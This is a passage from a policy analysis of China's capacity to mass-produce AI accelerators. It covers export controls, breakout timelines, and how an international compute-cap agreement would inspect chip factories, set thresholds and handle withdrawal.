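China's scanners also need maintenance by ASML about every six months, according to an expert cited by CNAS, which argues that withdrawing this service would significantly degrade China's fleet within a year. China's few experienced lithography engineers would then have to choose between keeping old machines running and developing new ones. But the evidence for the one-year figure is thin. Other toolmakers have argued that Chinese engineers would quickly take over such work, and a government in an emergency could strip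 some scanners for parts.

The US Congress may soon test this with the proposed MATCH Act. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the act would limit China's access to immersion DUV machines and to support for equipment already there, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, reports that this support includes repairs, software updates and training, and that allies who refused to align would face American controls on their tools.

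The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML is expected to get about a fifth of its 2026 revenue from China.

The proposal has been gaining support in Washington. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export control measures, apparently including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) calls this the last approval lawmakers needed to attach the three bills. Congress had not yet passed the package.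 IFP also recommends stronger controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment to extend the US lead in AI.

The 150 days could weaken the law's effect. At the 2024 rate, ASML would sell China about 37 more scanners in that time, enough to meet Beijing's whole target by the calculation above. Samsung's rush of memory shipments before the HBM controls suggests that buyers would use the time to stock up, although a scanner takes much longer to build than a memory stack.

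### Could older lines help?

A government could convert its 14 nm lines to 7 nm-class work or use them straight away to make simpler accelerators.

SMIC could convert its 14 nm lines to 7 nm because almost all of their equipment can also make 7 nm chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. But a converted line would process fewer wafers because multipatterning adds steps. A 28 nm line is a much worse candidate. Its immersion scanners are useful, but the factory would need new equipment and a new process to make fin-shaped transistors.

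Simpler accelerators avoid the conversion but provide less computing power. A 400 mm² die made at 14 nm, with the V100's speed per square millimetre, would reach about 61 TFLOP/s. With a defect density of 0.1 per cm², which is reasonable for a mature process, and the usual 80% packaging yield, a wafer of these dies would provide about 5 H100e. A 28 nm wafer might provide 2, because its transistors would be about half as dense and also slower.

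Suppose a line starts 10,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, conversion takes a year, and the converted line can process only half as many wafers.

| Use of the line | First accelerators | H100e a month |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to 7 nm-class | month 20 | 50,000 |
| 14 nm accelerators, design ready | month 5 | 50,000 |
| 14 nm accelerators, no design | month 23 | 50,000 |

On these assumptions, the line provides the same computing power whether or not it is converted. A state with a finished 14 nm design would have that computing power 15 months sooner by keeping the line at 14 nm. Without a finished design, converting the line would be slightly faster. Chinese companies have accelerator designs for TSMC's 16 nm-class process, which 3dtested reports they may still use for simplified chips of up to 30 billion transistors, but they would have to rework those designs for SMIC.

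The 14 nm route looks worse once the other components are counted, because it needs about eight accelerators per H100e instead of two, and correspondingly more packages, memory, network links and electricity. It makes sense mainly as a supplement, for a state that has plenty of ordinary memory and has prepared the design in advance. Conversion suits a programme lasting several years better.

### How long would a breakout take?

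The following example uses Ascend 950s at 10 H100e per wafer. The number of HBM stacks allows for the 20% of packages that fail, and the power figure includes cooling and networking.

| Target | Wafers | HBM stacks for 950DTs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 H100e | 1,600 | 160,000 | 43 MW |
| 160,000 H100e | 16,000 | 1.6 million | 430 MW |
| 1 million H100e | 100,000 | 10 million | 2.7 GW |

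The smallest target is enough for a frontier-sized training run at 40% utilisation. If memory is plentiful, the breakout time in months is:

breakout time = 8 + (wafers needed / wafers started per month) + 1

At 20,000 wafer starts a month, all for accelerators, reaching the three targets takes about 9, 10 and 14 months. The smallest target needs less than three days of wafer starts, so almost all of its nine months is waiting time.

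Without stored memory, the state depends on new Chinese HBM. The estimated supply for 2026 is enough for 240,000 950DTs, or 10,000 H100e a month. At that rate, supplying the 1.6 million stacks needed for 160,000 H100e would take 16 months. Five months for production and one for installation bring the total to 22 months. A million H100e would take almost nine years.

But the 2026 average is low because CXMT has only begun to expand. It is expected to reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of the year. If it does, and the state takes all of them along with XMC's output, production would be about 50,000 H100e a month, assuming each wafer supports 1.6 H100e as in Epoch AI's model. A million H100e would then take 25 months, or 19 if CXMT also keeps expanding on schedule.

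The next table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline assumes that accelerator production starts from nothing.

| Assumption | 16,000 H100e | 160,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with enough memory | 9 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| New Chinese HBM only, 2026 average rate | 9 | 22 | 106 |
| New Chinese HBM only, expected rate at the end of 2026 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
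| 4,500 wafers a month | 9 | 13 | 31 |
| 45,000 wafers a month | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 3.7 H100e per wafer | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| 16.5 H100e per wafer | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| TSMC's production time | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| No existing design | 27 | 28 | 32 |
| Huawei's accelerators already in production | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The time needed to produce a million H100e depends most on the supply of HBM, which can change it by years. Whether SMIC can start 20,000 or 45,000 wafers a month is disputed, but the difference changes the time by only three months. If CXMT raised its HBM stack yields from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, memory would no longer be the limit at the expected end-of-2026 rate.

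The state could also avoid HBM by making 950PRs, which need no stockpile. CXMT's recent process stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, according to a figure in Ahmad and Wagner. If three-quarters of each wafer is usable, one wafer provides roughly 2,000 GB. The memory for 950PRs totalling a million H100e would then take about 160,000 wafers, including packaging losses, or two weeks of CXMT's total output. So the baseline of 14 months is realistic for ordinary training, and the much longer times apply only to work that needs fast memory.

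How soon a state could reach the smaller targets depends mostly on whether its factories are already making accelerators. Huawei now uses about 4,500 wafers a month, which yields 45,000 H100e a month. A government that took over those chips could have 16,000 H100e within two weeks, plus the time to install them. A state whose factories had made no accelerators under a cap would need the full nine months. Stored dies and memory would shorten the wait to three months, two for packaging and one for installation, for as many accelerators as the stock and packaging capacity allowed.

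Power supply could delay only the largest target. Supplying 2.7 GW within 14 months would require building several gigawatt-scale sites at once, each about as fast as the quickest one now planned.

Even a complete loss of foreign servicing might come too late to stop a surge of this size. CNAS expects serious degradation within a year. At 20,000 wafers a month, the last of the 100,000 wafers would enter the factory in the fifth month and leave in the eleventh, before that year is over. A surge lasting several years would be much more vulnerable, because it would have to keep the same scanners running or replace them with Chinese ones.

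## What would a compute cap have to cover?

A cap that covered only data centres would let a state's chip factories keep producing, so most proposals also cover production. These proposals assume that very few companies can make the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and list the bottlenecks behind this assumption: TSMC for logic and advanced packaging, ASML for EUV machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory. They conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip and that, in the worst case, governments could halt production.

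Huawei's Ascend 950PR bypasses all of these bottlenecks. SMIC makes the chip's logic dies without EUV, and the memory is probably phone-type DRAM from CXMT. ASML built most of SMIC's DUV machines, but they are already in China.

The Chinese supply chain is concentrated too. SMIC is the country's only 7 nm-class foundry, so inspectors might have fewer factories to watch than in TSMC's chain. If China broke an agreement, other governments could cut off its supply of TSMC chips, but the Chinese government itself controls SMIC's factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges China's emerging supply chain and still considers monitoring feasible, which seems right as long as China cooperates.

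### What the proposals would inspect

Article VI of the same draft agreement sets detailed rules on production. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM, through testing, packaging and assembly, to the chips' arrival at a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, could also limit each year's production so that no state built up spare capacity for a breakout.

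Another article restricts research into better chip fabrication and more efficient AI chips. An outright ban would keep SMIC at roughly N+3 while TSMC kept processes about twice as dense, which China might find hard to accept. Better yields alone could raise SMIC's output by 65%, and it isn't clear whether the restriction would cover the engineering needed to achieve them. A production limit should therefore count finished computing power rather than wafers.

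Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track chip production. By their count, only three include factory inspections, and only two include production limits or export controls on factory equipment. The count of three may be slightly low, since Article VI provides for monitoring at factories. One of the eight, a 2025 proposal by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, includes production tracking and a registry of chip locations, but neither factory inspections nor production limits.

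Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because better distributed training methods may let many small data centres work as one. Inspectors would first locate the chips, through declarations or by monitoring factories, and then keep watching them. Scher and Thiergart expect political resistance to this, and suggest concentrating AI compute in fewer countries so that fewer governments have to cooperate. Any such agreement would still need China's cooperation.

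In 2023, Baker used methods from nuclear arms control to work out what a factory inspection might involve. Instruments on the machines would measure production. Inspectors would compare the building with its declared layout and look for undeclared machines, while monitors at the exits would check what left. Purchases of materials would provide another check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving former missile factories. Chips are harder to monitor because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside.

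The number of chip factories to inspect looks manageable. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern ones, while the IAEA has about 700 nuclear facilities under safeguards. He roughly estimates that interruptions from AI chip inspections would cost 0.006% of world output, three times as much as those from nuclear inspections. This assumes inspectors can measure a factory's production without stopping it, and he warns that the cost could be much higher if they can't.

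### Setting the threshold

Proposed limits on a single training run differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre each propose 10²⁷. On the earlier assumptions (180 days, 25% utilisation and 10 H100e per wafer), a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would need chips from 26 wafers, which SMIC's 7 nm line would start in about one hour at 20,000 wafers a month. A run at 10²⁵ would need 260 wafers, or about nine hours of starts, and a run at 10²⁷ would need 26,000, or about 39 days.

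A threshold can also limit speed. Miotti and colleagues would forbid systems faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, the speed of about 10,000 H100e. A system at that limit would take about 15 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 25% utilisation, which gives inspectors more time to notice it.

The strictest draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, since many capable models are already public and nobody can recall them. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft counts either total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers can't halve their count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

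If algorithmic progress made these limits too loose, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower them at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the Executive Council's approval, and either government could veto it.

### Could a state build a secret factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory can't make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. They expect this to change as thresholds fall. Even then, a secret factory would be easier to find than a secret data centre big enough to exceed the same threshold, so hidden data centres would become the problem first.

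Complexity seems to be the stronger of their two reasons. By the earlier estimate, a line with a single immersion scanner could process about 3,750 wafers a month, enough for 37,500 H100e, so even a minimal 7 nm-class line could supply a frontier-sized run every month. But that line would still need all the other machines in the process and people who could make hundreds of steps work together. Even with an experienced workforce, SMIC took two years to get from 14 nm to 7 nm. Lower thresholds would help a secret factory mainly by making simpler processes good enough. At the 10²⁴ limit, about 130 wafers from a 28 nm line would be enough in principle, and far more companies can run a 28 nm line than a 7 nm one.

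How easily data centres can be detected also depends on the threshold. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with about 10,000 H100e. The figure comes from a single public analysis, and they caution that active concealment could hide larger sites. Chips from older processes use more power for the same compute, so they should be easier to find. At 2.7 kW per H100e, including cooling and networking, 10 MW supports only about 3,700 H100e, and a frontier-sized run would draw about 70 MW. But a run at the 10²⁴ limit would draw only 0.7 MW, so its site would look like an ordinary commercial building.

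Barnett thinks new production is easier to track than existing chips, which assumes that production stays in a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the others, but would leave something like a million unaccounted for.

In China, however, outsiders know where the main factories are but not how much they make. Public estimates of SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity range from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. At 10 H100e per wafer, the difference is 250,000 H100e a month, so two months of it would equal the whole covert project in *Plan A*. Inspectors inside the factories could quickly determine their actual output.

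The nuclear record also suggests that inspectors' access to declared sites matters more than searching for hidden ones. Baker found no case in which a state diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA learned of undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. To find undeclared chip factories, Baker suggests satellite surveillance, inspections of suspicious sites, and monitoring of equipment suppliers' sales. Monitoring sales works well when the supplier is ASML, but it would be less reliable for Chinese toolmakers, because the government being monitored also controls their sales records.

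### A known factory that turns inspectors away

A state might also stop admitting inspectors to a known factory, a case neither argument covers. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out sovereignty, responses to violations, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Barnett treats refusal as a separate danger and cites the START treaties as evidence that even rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections. That is some reason to think China might agree to inspections, but little reason to think it would keep allowing them.

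The procedure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is weakest here because both inspecting a suspected site and collectively finding that a state has broken the rules require consensus on the Executive Council, where China would hold one of the two original seats. The draft also lets each party act alone on credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence. That party would normally try sanctions and other pressure first, and could then turn to cyber operations, seizure of chips or military strikes on hardware. So if China closed SMIC to inspectors, the agreement would depend on what the United States was prepared to do.

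Shutting inspectors out of a factory does at least give a clear warning. How early that warning comes depends on what the factory was making. If the agreement allowed monitored production of accelerators, some would already be in production, and the state could have 16,000 H100e running about a month after it shut inspectors out. If its factories had made no accelerators, reaching that total would take nine months.

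An annual limit on accelerators wouldn't add much warning time, because the state could switch SMIC's other 7 nm-class production to accelerators. To slow a breakout, the parties would have to limit all 7 nm-class capacity, which would mean fewer phone chips.

### What counts as an AI chip?

Companies design chips around legal definitions, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. A compute cap could define what it covers in several ways:

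| Basis of the rule | What it could miss | Burden on ordinary chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of HBM | Accelerators with phone-type memory or only SRAM | Small |
| Process node | Accelerators from lines older than the cutoff | Large with a 28 nm cutoff |
| Total performance of a cluster | Parts and factory capacity | Small |
| Accounts of dies and memory | Ordinary memory used in accelerators | Moderate |
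| Manufacturing tools | Unregistered machines | Large |

HBM alone is a poor test of whether a chip is an AI chip. The commentary on Article VI suggests recognising AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplication circuits, among other features. The 950PR probably has no HBM, so inspectors would have to recognise it by its circuits alone. The 950PRs expected in 2026 would provide about 375,000 H100e, enough for 14 frontier-sized runs at once.

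**Process node** has the opposite problem of covering too much. The draft calls a chip "advanced" if its process is 28 nm or better, which covers the 14 nm lines that could make simpler accelerators, but also phone processors and most modern DRAM. Because the draft defines AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, an accelerator made at 40 nm would strictly fall outside, though it would be so inefficient that this gap is probably minor. The draft would also need a more measurable criterion than a node name, such as transistor density. Vaguer terms, such as the "cutting-edge" chips in Baker's inspection scheme, are worse because a state could argue that the Ascend 950 isn't one.

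A cap on **total performance** is much harder to design around. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s, or more memory (1,280 GB). The limit is low enough that an unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of Ascend 950s would reach the speed limit at 32 chips, but it would pass the memory limit sooner, at 14 of the 96 GB 950DTs or 11 950PRs. Because the rule adds chips together, weak chips from a 14 nm line count too. With 16 GB each, 81 V100-class chips would exceed the memory limit. Groq's SRAM chips have almost no memory, but 43 of them would exceed the speed limit.

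This rule applies only to assembled chips, however, so it would not cover a stockpile of dies and HBM or an idle factory.

**Die and memory accounts** would cover the parts. Inspectors would need to count individual dies, because estimating from wafers and an assumed yield is too rough. If inspectors didn't know whether Huawei's 400 mm² dies yielded 35% or 57%, the estimate could be wrong by 6.5 H100e per wafer. At 4,500 wafers a month, that is 29,000 H100e a month, more than a frontier-sized run needs. The draft counts defective chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The same rule should apply to bare dies, since some that fail are still usable.

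Accounting for HBM would barely affect CXMT's other production, since HBM takes up less than a tenth of its wafers. Ordinary DRAM, which the 950PR uses, would be harder to track. Supplying enough 950PRs for a million H100e would take about 4% of CXMT's yearly output, so inspectors would have to follow phone and laptop memory very closely to notice it. For the 950PR, it makes more sense to count the logic dies.

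**Manufacturing tools** determine how many chips a state could make after it stopped complying. Under Article VI, transfers of equipment for AI chips need the Executive Council's consensus even between parties, while equipment for other advanced chips can move freely among them. But the same DUV scanner can print phone processors and accelerators, so whether its transfer needs consensus depends on how it is classified. Barnett recommends allowing such equipment only into countries likely to accept verification, which is still useful advice for EUV. Chinese companies already have many immersion DUV machines, so a register of installed machines, including Chinese ones, would probably do more than further limits on sales.

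None of these rules is enough alone. The cap could use a performance rule to define which chips and clusters it covers, accounts to track the parts, and a register of tools to limit capacity. The register would be the hardest to negotiate because it would affect ordinary industry the most.

### Open withdrawal

Satellites and whistleblowers can help detect secret production, but they are little use against a state that openly withdraws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice and give up its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment within that time. With a 28 nm definition, China would have to dismantle most of its modern chip industry, including its production of phone processors and memory. A government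 that believes its supreme interests are at stake seems unlikely to do that. The draft's commentary concedes that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The first START treaty required six months and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. The four months are meant to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that is building a data centre. The paper recommends no withdrawal clause if no outside state has a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

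A short notice period lets a state respond quickly to an outsider, while a long one protects the other parties from the state that is leaving. But long notice protects them only if inspectors keep control of production until it expires. A state that already makes accelerators could have 160,000 H100e in about five months, so without that control it could finish a breakout of that size well before its withdrawal took effect.

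The draft's commentary mentions stronger barriers. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters. New chips could require licences that several parties had to keep renewing, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries. These measures would work on chips made under the agreement but not on chips that SMIC made after China left, because China could build those without locks.

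For such chips, the parties would have to limit factory capacity while the agreement was still in force. The most drastic version would decommission both the world's AI chips and their supply chain, and the draft estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft lets production continue because its drafters wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI and were optimistic about inspection and enforcement. That choice is easier to defend when a country imports its accelerators than when it can make them itself.
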